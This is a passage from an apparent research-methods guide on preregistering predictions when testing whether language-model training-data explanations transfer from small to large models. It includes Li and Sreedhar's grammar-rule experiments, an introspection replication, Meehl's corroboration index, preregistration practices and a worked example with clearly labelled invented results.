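Li and Sreedhar ran no intervention on a model with more than 11.5 million parameters. Above that size, they only tested public checkpoints of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and one OLMo model with 1 billion. All six learned the pronoun rule early in training, but the smaller ones later lost it while the larger ones kept it. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that editing the supporting examples would destroy the rule in the larger models.

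They had predicted that smaller models would lose more of the rule, and the rank correlation between size and final accuracy was 0.894. The three largest models probably tied for first place and the other two came in the predicted order, since that would give this value and the collapse had disappeared by 410 million parameters. That arrangement would occur by chance once in 20 times, so it is moderate evidence for the prediction. Two other predictions failed. One, about how far accuracy would fall in the smallest model, missed its limit by 0.008, and the other was about which models would be borderline cases.

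Across the whole study, Li and Sreedhar recorded 42 predictions before they read the data that would decide them:

| Group of predictions | Passed | Failed | Unscoreable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules survive in unedited text | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Public models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Theory of where the survival limit lies | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Internal measures | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Restoring the pronoun rule | 3 | 3 | 2 |
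| Restoring it with different timing | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Removing the pronoun rule | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Removing the "an" rule | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New sentence types | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 12 | 8 |

Two of the seven falsifiers that applied were triggered. One was the failure to restore the pronoun rule. The other concerned a prediction that the rule would have lost out by the end of every web run, but one run still got 77% of the conflict items right.

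The totals of passes and failures summarize the evidence poorly because some predictions matter more than others. The attempt to restore the rule had as many passes as failures, but its main prediction failed. One pass was for the prediction that a dose of 0.01 would not restore the rule, which was bound to come true once a dose of 3 had failed to restore it. The specification should therefore name the prediction that decides the test, so that minor successes can't outweigh it.

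### Results that have to occur together

When an explanation predicts a combination of results, researchers have to say whether all of them must appear in the same reply and at the same dose. A study of whether models can detect changes to their own activations shows why.

Lindsey (2026) added a vector for a concept to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed one, named the concept, did so before its own text could reveal the answer, and remained coherent. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four conditions in about 20% of trials.

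An independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, to see whether large models trained to act as assistants generally have this ability. In 400 trials with two concepts, "love" and "all caps", the model never met all four conditions. It also never reported a thought in 80 trials without an added vector.

At low doses, the replies were coherent but didn't mention the concept. At high doses, the model named the concept, but its replies were nonsense, such as "caps" repeated over and over. No dose produced a coherent reply that named the concept. A researcher who required only that the model name the concept could have reported a successful replication. But the repetition is better explained by the vector pushing its concept into the output, which doesn't require the model to be aware of the change.

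Whether the model counts as lacking the ability depends on how high a success rate matters. The 400 trials covered 20 combinations of concept, dose and prompt, with 20 trials each. If the true success rate for one combination were 20%, the chance of seeing no successes in its 20 trials would be about 1%, but at a true rate of 5% it would be 36%. The result is good evidence against a rate as high as Claude's at the settings tested, but it doesn't rule out a much lower one. The researcher also ran the model at reduced numerical precision, which might have disturbed its activations. The result therefore doesn't establish that large models other than Claude lack the ability.

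### Whether a near miss is a failure

Li and Sreedhar counted the miss of 0.008 as a failure, as their rule required. The argument for being this strict is that a limit doesn't constrain researchers if they can waive it after seeing the result. If they excuse a miss of 0.008, they will find it hard not to excuse one of 0.02.

But their test could not measure accuracy that precisely. It had only 12 conflict items for the pronoun rule, so a single answer changed accuracy at a checkpoint by 0.083, about ten times the size of the miss. A rule based on confidence intervals would probably have classed the result as inconclusive. It would have done the same if accuracy had landed 0.008 on the other side of the limit, so such a rule makes narrow successes inconclusive as well as narrow failures.

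Meehl's *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) also argues that a near miss can be good evidence for a theory. It holds that a theory gains support by predicting things that would be a strange coincidence if the theory were false, and that narrowly missing a precise prediction can be such a coincidence. Suppose one theory predicts a value above 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, another predicts 0.1 to 0.3, and the result is 0.4. Only the first prediction was correct, but the second missed by only 0.1 after ruling out 90% of the scale.

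Meehl proposed an index to express this, which Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, explains as follows:

index = (1 − miss/range) × (1 − width/range)

The miss is the distance from the result to the nearest edge of the predicted interval, the width is the size of that interval, and the range covers all the values that were plausible beforehand. If a model agrees with half of the false statements, its agreement can fall or rise by up to 100%, so the range is 200 points. A predicted cut of 30% to 50% then has an index of 0.89 if the result is 28%. A prediction that agreement will fall by any amount has an index of only 0.50, even when it comes true.

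But the index can't replace the verdicts. If the intervention had no effect, the prediction of 30% to 50% would still have an index of 0.77, well above that of the successful directional prediction. Meehl regarded the index as rough. It is more useful for comparing misses of equally precise predictions, where a result of 28% would have a higher index than one of 12%.

The researchers should keep the verdict and also report how far the result was from the band. A cut of 28% with an interval from 27% to 29% is real but too small by the rules, and they should say so. They can add that it came within 2 points of the band, which is a reason to keep working on the explanation instead of dropping it.

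### When researchers may amend the explanation

Meehl follows the philosopher Imre Lakatos in separating the core of a theory from its auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, he considers it reasonable to change those assumptions to save the core if the theory has already made risky predictions that came true or nearly did. The change should also follow from the theory's own ideas and lead to new predictions that pass new tests. A theory that needs repeated repairs without predicting anything new is in decline.

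In a transfer test, the original verdict therefore stands, and the amendment becomes a new prediction for new data. Suppose the researcher explains the 9% cut by assuming that the removed heads were one of four equal groups. This keeps the core idea and changes only the assumed number of groups. The 9% can't count as support, because the researcher chose the number four to fit it. But the amendment implies that removing two of the groups will cut agreement by about 18% and removing all four by about 36%. The researcher has not yet made those removals, so the amended explanation can still fail.

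In their restoration experiment, Li and Sreedhar had spread the added sentences evenly over the training run, so about a third of them came after the rule had collapsed. This might have explained the failure. After reading the first results but before training any new model, they wrote a dated amendment predicting that the full dose would restore the rule if it all came before the collapse and would fail if it came afterwards. They also stated what they would conclude from each possible outcome.

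They then trained three new models on each schedule. None of the models given the early dose recovered, though one got every conflict item right while the added sentences continued and lost the rule again once they stopped. The late dose also failed, as predicted. The amendment had not turned any failure into a success, and the objection about timing was now much weaker. The internal measure was valid in only one of the three early runs, so the two predictions that depended on it could not be scored.

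A second amendment is still untested. Li and Sreedhar theorized that whether a model keeps a rule depends on the ratio of the rule's support to the support for the competing pattern, but both ranking predictions from this theory failed. They then found that their counting method missed many examples in web text, including every case with a girl's name. A simpler count fits the results, since it gives a ratio below 1 only for the two rules that the models lost. They do not claim this fit as confirmation, and have reserved 18 trained models with new seeds, which they have not yet examined, to test the revised theory.

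Those models can show whether the outcomes repeat, but they are a fairly easy test of the theory. They use the same training texts as before, so the ratios are the same, and the simpler count already fits the results from those texts. A prediction about a different rule or a new collection of text would be a harder test of the revised theory.

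## Freezing the prediction before the large run

Tolerance bands and verdict rules are of little use if researchers can change them after seeing the large model's result. Before the run, researchers therefore preregister them by writing everything down, freezing the document and giving it a date others can check.

Medical researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s, originally to help find patients. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, trace preregistration in its present sense to a parapsychology journal in the 1970s. Psychologists adopted it much later, after many published findings had failed to replicate.

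Machine learning researchers tried a stricter version at NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers judged papers that contained a protocol but no results, and the authors ran the experiments after acceptance (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, *The pre-registration workshop*). Such papers are usually called registered reports. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a lighter version that needs no reviewers, only a third party to date the document.

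### What the record contains

For a transfer test, the frozen record should contain:

- the small-model results and the curves fitted to them
- the predicted effect at each dose and model size, with tolerance bands, and the forecast from plain extrapolation
- the exact large model, the doses and the test items
- the code that computes the outcome measure
- the controls, the side-effect budget and the validity checks
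- the verdict rules
- the exclusions, meaning which outputs or runs will not count
- the stopping rule, meaning how much data the researchers will collect and when they will abandon a run.

Vaccaro published a template at the ICML conference in 2026 for experiments that use AI agents as participants, and much of it applies here. Researchers using it specify the exact version of the model, which for a downloadable model means a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) and any reduction in numerical precision. They also provide the full text of every prompt and explain how they will treat refusals and malformed answers. If a language model scores the answers, they specify its version and prompt too.

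Researchers also have to disclose their pilot work. Someone who tried fifteen prompts before choosing one has done nothing wrong, but may have chosen the prompt that happened to give the expected pattern. In a transfer test, researchers likewise have to disclose how many interventions and measures they tried on small models.

According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), registration forms ask for the amount of data to prevent optional stopping, which means collecting data until the result fits the hypothesis. A researcher who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result gets a false alarm about 14% of the time.

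The record should also cover repairs, because researchers tend to look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them. Under the plan frozen for *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), any repair that changes the requests to the model, the reading of its answers or the scoring must have a new label and be kept separate from the earlier results. Researchers can avoid some repairs by running the outcome code on invented data before the freeze and checking that it returns each verdict when it should.

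### What researchers may still adjust

| Stage | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | Trying any intervention, dose, measure or curve | Leaving failed attempts out of the record |
| Large model, before the test | Finding the corresponding heads, measuring activation lengths, matching doses on unrelated prompts, testing the unmodified model | Measuring the intervention's effect on the outcome |
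| Large model, from the test onwards | Adding analyses labelled as exploratory | Changing the predictions, outcome measure, test items, controls, budgets or verdict rules |

In the middle stage, researchers need some numbers that only the large model can give them, but they can freeze the rule that produces those numbers in advance. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, needed to know how long after its creation a market notice became public. Their rule was to take the 99th percentile of the measured delays, round it up to a multiple of five minutes and use at least 15 minutes. The 43 notices they timed gave 24.5 minutes, so they used 25. Counting only the types of notice used in the study would have given 30, but the rule covered all notices.

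Matching doses on unrelated prompts works the same way. Vaccaro's template allows staged plans of this kind, such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy is above 90%, as long as the researchers write the rule before the pilot.

Freezing the prediction takes two steps. Hofman and colleagues' template has one form to complete before training a model and another to complete before testing it. The first covers the question, outcome, data, measure of success and baselines. The second covers the finished model, any changes to the first form and any earlier access to the test data. In a transfer test, researchers would complete the first form before working with the large model, and the second after matching the doses but before measuring the outcome.

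Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the template to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. Several had to be reminded to commit to one option. One student came to prefer another way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. When asked what they would do if the test accuracy was disappointing, three of the six described steps that would reuse the test data. Six people in 90-minute sessions are too small a sample to show how common this is, but clearly not everyone learned from filling in the form why the test data can be used only once.

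### Proving the date

| Method | What others can check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry, such as OSF or AsPredicted | The text and an independent date | Researchers can register several versions and mention only one |
| Commit (a saved snapshot) in a public repository | The text and the order of changes | The commit's date comes from the researcher's own computer, and the history can be rewritten |
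| Local file with a hash | That the file still matches the hash | Nobody else knows when the file was written |

Lin and colleagues used the third method and acknowledged its limits: "Publishing the hashes shows that files are unchanged, not when they were frozen." Someone could write the predictions after seeing the results, compute a hash and publish both. Researchers can rule this out in minutes by posting the hash before the run somewhere a third party will date it, which shows that the file existed by then. They can keep the file itself private until they publish, so nobody can copy their idea.

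Fukushima's prediction about groups of debating agents was also in a local file, which is weak proof of when it was written. But the prediction failed, and weak proof of date matters mainly for successful predictions, since nobody has much reason to backdate a failed one.

A public commit is better evidence if the researchers push it (copy it to a server they don't control) before the run. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) tested five models in sequence, and the researchers pushed a separate document for each model, along with the untouched test data, before its final test. They used lessons from the earlier models to set the pass marks for the later ones. This is legitimate, but it means that the later pass marks partly test plain extrapolation.

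For registries, the main worry is multiple registrations. AsPredicted flags near-duplicates, and OSF makes registrations public after a waiting period.

Even a perfectly reliable date shows only when the document existed, not whether the researchers had already seen the data. In Lin and colleagues' study, every price spike in the test period had happened, and the prices were public, before the first freeze. Readers have to trust the researchers' own records that they hadn't looked at the prices.

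### Amendments and data set aside

An amendment to the plan is acceptable if it leaves the original text in place and gives its date, its reason and the data the researchers had seen by then. The log for *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) records that the study used 287 requests instead of the planned 300, added a dose after the freeze and simplified the calculation of the confidence intervals. The researchers also tried a calculation closer to the planned one, and all ten comparisons it affected stayed above zero. Reporting both versions, when possible, is the best way to handle a deviation.

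Lin and colleagues made 44 dated amendments in the five days between their two freezes, many of them prompted by results on development data. One added a hypothesis because the development data looked favourable, so they did not count those data as evidence for it. They made all 44 amendments before opening the test data. They opened the test data once, using a frozen script that made every forecast before reading any outcome.

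Researchers can also record how confident they are in each prediction. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) gives a confidence for each of the original study's fourteen predictions. Seven held, four failed and three had split results. Over many predictions, readers can use such records to check whether the ones a researcher was 90% sure of held about 90% of the time.

An amendment made after the test needs new data, such as the models that Li and Sreedhar trained and left unexamined. They had chosen the random seeds for these models before using those seeds in any training run. Few teams can afford spare training runs of a large model, but they can set aside test items, concepts or saved checkpoints. New items offer weaker protection than new models, because a researcher who has seen how a model responds to the old items can guess how it will respond to the new ones.

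### When the large model already exists

If the intervention requires a new training run, the modified model doesn't exist yet when the prediction is registered, and its training record can show when the run started. But anyone can download an existing model and try removing heads or adding a vector within hours.

Researchers must register a clinical trial before they assign the first patient a treatment. Søgaard and colleagues see no such clear deadline in language research, where most studies use existing data. They imagine Hippocrates examining soldiers with head wounds. He finds support for one of his two hypotheses and registers only that one before "testing" it on the same soldiers. His registration would be misleading even though its date was genuine.

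Researchers who use an existing model should say what they have already run on it and which published results they know. They can also use new test items, or ask a team that has never worked with the model to run the test. Vaccaro's template includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun. Signing makes lying riskier, but outsiders usually can't check whether the statement is true.

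### Registering for the next model

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to prevent *p*-hacking, which is trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run the test on the first eligible model released afterwards.

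They tried this on two questions with known answers. In one, language models judged which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The right answer is presumably none, since the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, the models judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories in each of 100 food diaries. The later day should have fewer about half the time. A result counted as a false finding if the models labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

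Thomas and colleagues tested 11 configurations, meaning combinations of prompt and settings, on 20 models from four companies. Whenever a configuration gave a false finding on one model, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released:

| | Reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False findings | 23 | 44 |
| Not repeated on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| 95% interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |
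| False findings as a share of all valid results | 12% | 24% |

They also followed their own protocol, registering the study on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had given false findings on the last model before registration, six did not do so on Grok 4.20. Even when a dishonest researcher registered the most promising configuration, at least 60% of the false findings failed to repeat. Real effects were detected about as often on the next model as in a repeat on the same model. Someone who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for the next release.

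The last row of the table, a count from the paper's full results, gives a baseline for the 73%. In the food diaries, 76% of all valid results were not false findings, so a configuration that had just produced a false finding was hardly more likely than any other to produce one again. Most of the false findings were probably luck, since a model that chose at random would pick the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time. In the reviews, false findings repeated 26% of the time, compared with 12% overall, so some prompts probably did bias one model after another. The protocol therefore protects well against luck but less well against a bias that models share. A transfer test would still need matched controls, because a vector that damages one large model may well damage the next.

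Waiting for a newer model is not enough. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a false finding under at least one configuration, so a researcher who hadn't committed to a configuration could still have searched for one that gave a false finding.

Transfer tests require some changes. Thomas and colleagues reached their models through an online service, which is enough for testing prompts but not for removing heads. A transfer test has to use the next model with downloadable weights that falls within the range of sizes and designs the explanation covers, which may mean a longer wait. The rule for choosing the model must be exact enough that a stranger could tell whether a new model qualifies. It could exclude any model that agrees with fewer than 20% of false statements, provided that the researchers check this before they intervene. Otherwise they could exclude models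 that gave disappointing results.

A model also exists before its release date. Grok 4.20 had presumably been trained before the registration, which came six days before its release, so the protocol protects only against exploration by outsiders. The developer's employees would have to register before they had access to the model.

### Objections

Some researchers fear that preregistration will slow exploration. One of the two characters in Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue argues that many good studies start from curiosity about a model, with no hypothesis to register. He adds that if registered work earns more trust, supervisors will push students towards safe, predictable questions. Most of this objection can be answered, though the pull towards safe questions is harder to prevent. Only the test needs registering, so researchers can still explore small models freely and report surprises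 in the large one as exploratory. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2026), in *Why, When, And How To (Or Not To) Preregister A Simulation Study*, argue that late studies of mature methods tend to benefit more from preregistration than early studies of new ones. A transfer test comes late, after an explanation has worked on small models.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration is necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can try hundreds of versions without anyone knowing. This is a reply to those who say preregistration is pointless for such experiments. The argument applies to adding vectors and removing heads. The cost of a large training run limits how often researchers can repeat it, but they can rescore its results as often as they like.

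Registering a plan can keep a report honest, but it does not make a weak test informative. Before fitting any models, Lin and colleagues froze their first hypothesis, that notices read by a language model would improve forecasts for the next hour. The final models gave nearly the same forecasts with and without the notices, so the researchers recorded that they expected no meaningful difference, and they found none. Their test period also had only five price spikes. For forecasts of the next day, the measured improvement was 0.37%, with an interval from −9.74% to 1.39%, which neither established nor ruled out a useful effect. Researchers can guard against an uninformative test by calculating beforehand what it could detect, and by having outsiders review the design while it can still change, as in a registered report.

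In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (2026), Maziarz argues that even perfect preregistration would leave the literature unreliable. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, and results often depend on small design choices. Teams can therefore register different designs in the hope of a novel result, a practice Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". The studies would contradict one another even if each was sound. In transfer tests, one team might register removing attention heads in one model while another registers adding a steering vector in a second model, each expecting its choice to give the more surprising answer.

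Vaccaro's template partly addresses this by having researchers register a whole set of models, prompts and doses, along with a rule for combining the results. Deriving the design from the explanation also leaves them less room for choice. Neither changes what journals reward. If 20 teams test a false explanation at the 5% level, one should find support for it by luck, and readers need to know about the other 19. A public registry makes that possible, but readers may have to search it themselves. Maziarz cites an analysis in which reports of about half of preregistered psychology experiments omitted some of the registered hypotheses.

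## A complete specification, worked through

Li and Sreedhar changed "an" to "a" in the training text of an 11.5-million-parameter model, and nobody has reported the same experiment on a large one. The specification below describes how to repeat it on a model with about 1 billion parameters. Its design, forecasts and large-model results are invented, but the small-model accuracies and word counts are real.

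### Claim and edit

The claim is that the evidence ratio determines how well a model follows the "an" rule, and that a given ratio leads to the same accuracy at every model size. The evidence ratio is the number of examples that support the rule divided by the number that contradict it.

The claim includes the ratio because an effect can persist in large models even when the explanation for it in small models no longer holds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) studies a short warm-up on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary training. Earlier researchers thought this helped small models by preparing them for grammar. The benefit persisted up to 7 billion parameters, but it did not consistently come with better grammar scores. Similarly, editing the examples could weaken the "an" rule in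 a large model even if the ratio were irrelevant.

As in the small model's experiment, the edit changes a random share of the "an"s before vowels to "a" in TinyStories, and training lasts 4,400 steps, or 288 million tokens. Web text would be more typical for a large model, but if the researchers changed both the text and the model's size, they couldn't tell which had caused a failure. The dose would also be uncertain with web text. Li and Sreedhar give an evidence ratio of 2.50 for "an" there, but the web ratios that decided their predictions rested on only 5 to 85 examples. With TinyStories, however, the result will apply only to a large model trained on very little text for its size.

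### Outcome measure

The primary outcome measure is accuracy on 400 new conflict items. For example, after "She ate", the model must give "an apple" a higher probability than "a apple" to be correct. A tie counts as wrong. The researchers average accuracy over the last tenth of the checkpoints.

They score the whole phrase because the probability of the article alone also depends on the other nouns that could follow it. Suppose the model gives "a" a probability of 0.20 and "an" 0.02, since most nouns take "a". It gives "apple" a probability of 0.0005 after "a" and 0.10 after "an". "An apple" is then 20 times as probable as "a apple", although "a" alone is ten times as probable as "an".

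A model must already have chosen the noun to predict the right article before it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and checked the next word. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models always predicted "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually predicted "an" when the coming noun required it. A test that scored only the article might therefore make an unedited 1-billion-parameter model seem to lack the a/an rule.

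### Doses

The doses are evidence ratios of 23.4 (no edit), 0.92, 0.47, 0.32, 0.11 and 0, the same as in the small model. They are ratios rather than shares of words edited because the claim is about ratios. Editing half the supporting examples would give a ratio of 0.56 in a text that started at 2.50, compared with 0.92 in TinyStories.

The last dose, the full flip, tests very little. It leaves no example of "an" before a vowel, so any account predicts the model will lose the rule. Li and Sreedhar also trained a program that only counts word sequences, and it scored 0.00 after the full flip of their pronoun edit. The full flip can still show whether the edit reached the model, but the test depends on the middle doses.

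### Sizes to train first

The researchers first train models with about 135, 285 and 519 million parameters, and then one with 1.07 billion. All four use the small model's design, which comes from nanochat, an open training program. At each size, the researchers choose the learning rate that gives the lowest loss on unedited text and use it for every dose.

Researchers can try out the test items on public, unedited models before training anything. jkminder describes 24 nanochat models in *d12 optimized 286m seed1* and 28 with a plainer design in *d16 268m seed4*. These models learned from web text and have 135 to 973 million parameters, with four or eight seeds per size. If the models fail many items, the items are faulty or unsuitable.

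The researchers also repeat the small-model experiment with 20 new seeds per dose, because the published averages are based on three seeds. They then recentre each tolerance band on the average of all 23 seeds, following a rule fixed beforehand. The numbers below are for the case where the new seeds leave the averages unchanged.

### Two competing predictions

The claim implies that accuracy follows the same curve at every model size, so the large model should match the small one at each dose. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) give some reason to expect this in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They found that models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters go through similar phases in training, and that word frequency, common word sequences and similarity to the context explain up to 98% of the variation in the models' word predictions.

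The public Pythia models point the other way, since the related pronoun rule no longer collapsed from 410 million parameters upward. Larger models may therefore keep a rule on weaker evidence, which would shift the curve. To put a number on the shift, the researchers fit a curve to the four middle doses of the small model, where *r* is the evidence ratio:

accuracy = 1/(1 + (0.54/*r*)^1.25)

By this formula, the small model needs a ratio of about 1.64 to reach an accuracy of 0.8. The pronoun rule had a ratio of 0.46 in Li and Sreedhar's web text. If the ratio was similar in the Pythia models' text, the 410-million-parameter model kept the rule at a ratio about 3.6 times lower than the small model needs. Extending that trend to 1.07 billion parameters gives a factor of 5, so the large model at a ratio of 0.11 should do as well as the small one at 0.55. This estimate is rough because it is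 based on a different rule and an assumed ratio for Pythia's text.

| Evidence ratio | Share of "an" changed to "a" | Same curve (band) | Shifted curve (band) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 50% | 0.67 (0.49 to 0.85) | 0.94 (0.76 to 1) |
| 0.47 | 66.7% | 0.49 (0.31 to 0.67) | 0.86 (0.68 to 1) |
| 0.32 | 75% | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.47) | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.98) |
| 0.11 | 90% | 0.13 (0 to 0.31) | 0.51 (0.33 to 0.69) |
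| 0 | 100% | 0 (0 to 0.18) | 0 (0 to 0.18) |

Each band extends 0.18 on either side of its prediction, slightly less than half the smallest gap between the two predictions at ratios of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.11. The researchers use the results at these three ratios to decide the test because no result there can fit both predictions. They also report the result at 0.92 but don't use it for this, because the bands overlap there.

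The intermediate sizes should already show which way the curve is going. At a ratio of 0.32, the claim predicts 0.29 at every size, while the shifted curve predicts 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 at the three intermediate sizes. The researchers register both predictions before training these models and do not revise them afterwards.

Accuracy could also fall below both curves, so the verdicts have to cover that outcome too. A model that matched the counts in the edited text exactly would prefer "a" wherever it was more common, and would score close to zero at a ratio of 0.47. The word-counting program behaved much like this, scoring 0.17 on the pronoun rule when the evidence was about evenly balanced.

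### Plain extrapolation and a mixed dose

Nobody has explained why larger public models kept the pronoun rule, so the shifted curve is one form of plain extrapolation. Copying the small model's accuracies is another, and it gives the same numbers as the claim. A result on the small model's curve would therefore be evidence against the shift but would hardly favour the claim over copying.

The researchers need a dose for which copying gives a different forecast. They can reach a ratio of 0.47 by another route, changing 20% of the supporting "an"s to "a" and 68.6% to "the", which supports neither side. With the TinyStories counts of supporting and contradicting examples, the new ratio is

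(0.114 × 485,862)/(20,731 + 0.2 × 485,862) = 0.47

The predicted accuracy is again 0.49, with a band from 0.31 to 0.67. A forecast based on the small model's share changed to "a" would give about 0.84, and one based on its share changed to anything would give about 0.15. Both forecasts lie outside the band.

This prediction is risky because taking away support may do less harm than adding contradictions. Li and Sreedhar cite studies that removed the direct examples of a construction and found that models still learned it from indirect evidence. The researchers do not try the mixed dose on smaller models first, because copying those models' results would then give a forecast for it as well.

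### Control edit

The control changes "the" to "a" before words that begin with a consonant, as in "a dog" for "the dog". The researchers run it at the three deciding doses and change as many tokens at each dose as the real edit does, about 324,000 at a ratio of 0.47. The control makes "a" more common by the same amount but adds no example that contradicts the rule. If the real edit works only by making the model favour "a" in general, the control should work too.

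The control is predicted to lower accuracy by less than 0.10 at each dose. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) shows that such a small effect is realistic. There, further training a 124-million-parameter model on text edited to strengthen one sentence pattern shifted the model's preference by 0.73 on the paper's scale, averaged over five seeds. The control edit shifted it by 0.03.

The match isn't perfect, because "a dog" is ordinary English and "a apple" is not. The real edit therefore makes the text odder, so the researchers should report how much harder the edited words are to predict in each version.

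### Protected abilities

The protected abilities are the pronoun rule, negation and irregular past tenses, which the edit hardly affected in the small model. Each may fall by at most 0.05, and the whole 95% interval must be within that limit. Perplexity on unedited stories, not counting articles before vowels, may rise by at most 5%. The 5% limit is a judgement, though all the edits in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* stayed within it on the paper's own test text.

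General benchmarks would be a poor choice. A model trained only on children's stories scores too low on them to drop much further, and the scores are noisy. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that the scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models on such tests varied widely between seeds, even when only the starting parameters differed.

The protected abilities should not include choosing "an" before an adjective, as in "an old dog", because the edit changes those examples too. In the small model, accuracy on them fell from 0.99 to 0.64 at a ratio of 0.47 and to 0.03 at a ratio of 0.11. The researchers list this fall as a predicted side effect.

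### Seeds

The researchers train 12 seeds per condition. At the four middle doses, the small model's accuracy had a typical standard deviation of 0.135 between seeds. The 95% interval for an average of 12 seeds therefore extends 0.09 on each side, which fits inside a band of 0.18. With three seeds it would extend 0.34 on each side, so even an average exactly on the prediction could not pass. If the claim is right, 12 seeds give about an 80% chance that all three deciding doses and the mixed dose pass.

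The large model may vary less, but the specification doesn't rely on this. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained from different seeds agree more reliably on function words, such as articles, than on content words.

Ten conditions with 12 seeds each make 120 runs of the large model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives a little over an hour per run on one H100, a chip widely used for training. Willison (2026) quotes $73 for three hours on eight of these chips, or about $3 per chip-hour, so all 120 runs would cost about $500.

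### Validity checks and verdicts

The result is unscoreable unless all of these conditions hold:

- Unedited large models score at least 0.90 on the conflict items.
- In at least 10 of the 12 runs at each dose, the model scores at least 0.80 on agreement items, such as "a dog" against "an dog".
- A recount of each edited text gives the intended ratio to within 1%.
- Two scoring programs give the same verdicts on invented results. Li and Sreedhar used this check for their pronoun edits, with a second program written from the registered text without reference to the first one's code.

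If a run diverges, the researchers rerun it with the next seed on their registered list. They then apply the following rules in order and take the verdict from the first that fits. In these rules, "all three" means the 95% intervals at ratios of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.11.

| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unscoreable | A validity check fails |
| No support | The control lowers accuracy by 0.10 or more at any dose, or the edit breaks the side-effect budget |
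| Same curve | All three lie in the same-curve bands |
| Shifted curve | All three lie in the shifted-curve bands |
| Absent | All three lie above 0.86, within 0.10 of the small model's unedited accuracy |
| Real but too small | All three lie above the same-curve bands and below 0.86 |
| Too large | The intervals at 0.47 and 0.32 lie below the same-curve bands |
| Inconclusive | Anything else |

If any of the three intervals lies entirely outside its same-curve band, the claim's prediction has failed, even if the overall verdict is "inconclusive". The researchers score the mixed dose only after a verdict of "same curve".

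### Invented result 1: the prediction fits

| Condition | Real edit (95% interval) | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.96 | – |
| 0.92 | 0.71 (0.62 to 0.80) | – |
| 0.47 | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.54) | 0.95 |
| 0.32 | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.40) | 0.96 |
| 0.11 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.00 | – |
| 0.47, mixed | 0.52 (0.44 to 0.60) | – |

In all three invented results, the validity checks pass and the edits stay within the side-effect budget.

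The verdict is "same curve". All three deciding intervals lie within their bands, and the shifted curve fails at each of those doses. The mixed dose also passes, whereas matching the small model by share of words changed would have predicted 0.84 or 0.15. The mixed-dose result is the best evidence for the ratio itself.

The researchers can now claim that the evidence ratio predicts how well models with up to 1.07 billion parameters follow the "an" rule when they learn from TinyStories, but they can't extend this claim to web text or other rules. The permitted next step is to write a new specification for web text, starting with a proper count of its evidence ratio.

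### Invented result 2: half the predicted effect

| Condition | Real edit (95% interval) | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.96 | – |
| 0.92 | 0.82 (0.77 to 0.87) | – |
| 0.47 | 0.73 (0.68 to 0.78) | 0.96 |
| 0.32 | 0.63 (0.58 to 0.68) | 0.95 |
| 0.11 | 0.55 (0.50 to 0.60) | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.01 | – |
| 0.47, mixed | 0.80 (0.74 to 0.86) | – |

Accuracy falls at every step and the control has no effect, so a directional prediction would have passed. But the drops at the middle doses are only about half as large as predicted, so the verdict is "real but too small". The full flip works as well as it did in the small model, so testing only that dose would have missed the shortfall.

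The shifted curve doesn't pass either, because the interval at 0.32 extends below its band. Another shift factor wouldn't fix this, because the small model's curve would have to shift by a factor of 2.5 to match the result at 0.47 and by nearly 6 to match the one at 0.11.

The researchers must report that the claim's prediction failed at this size. They may look through the finished runs for a reason, as long as they label the search exploratory. They might suspect, for example, that the large model learns the article separately for each noun. Some nouns should then take "an" in nearly every seed and others in almost none. They can register this prediction and test it on new seeds, with nouns they have not yet scored.

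### Invented result 3: the control works too

| Condition | Real edit (95% interval) | Control edit |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.96 | – |
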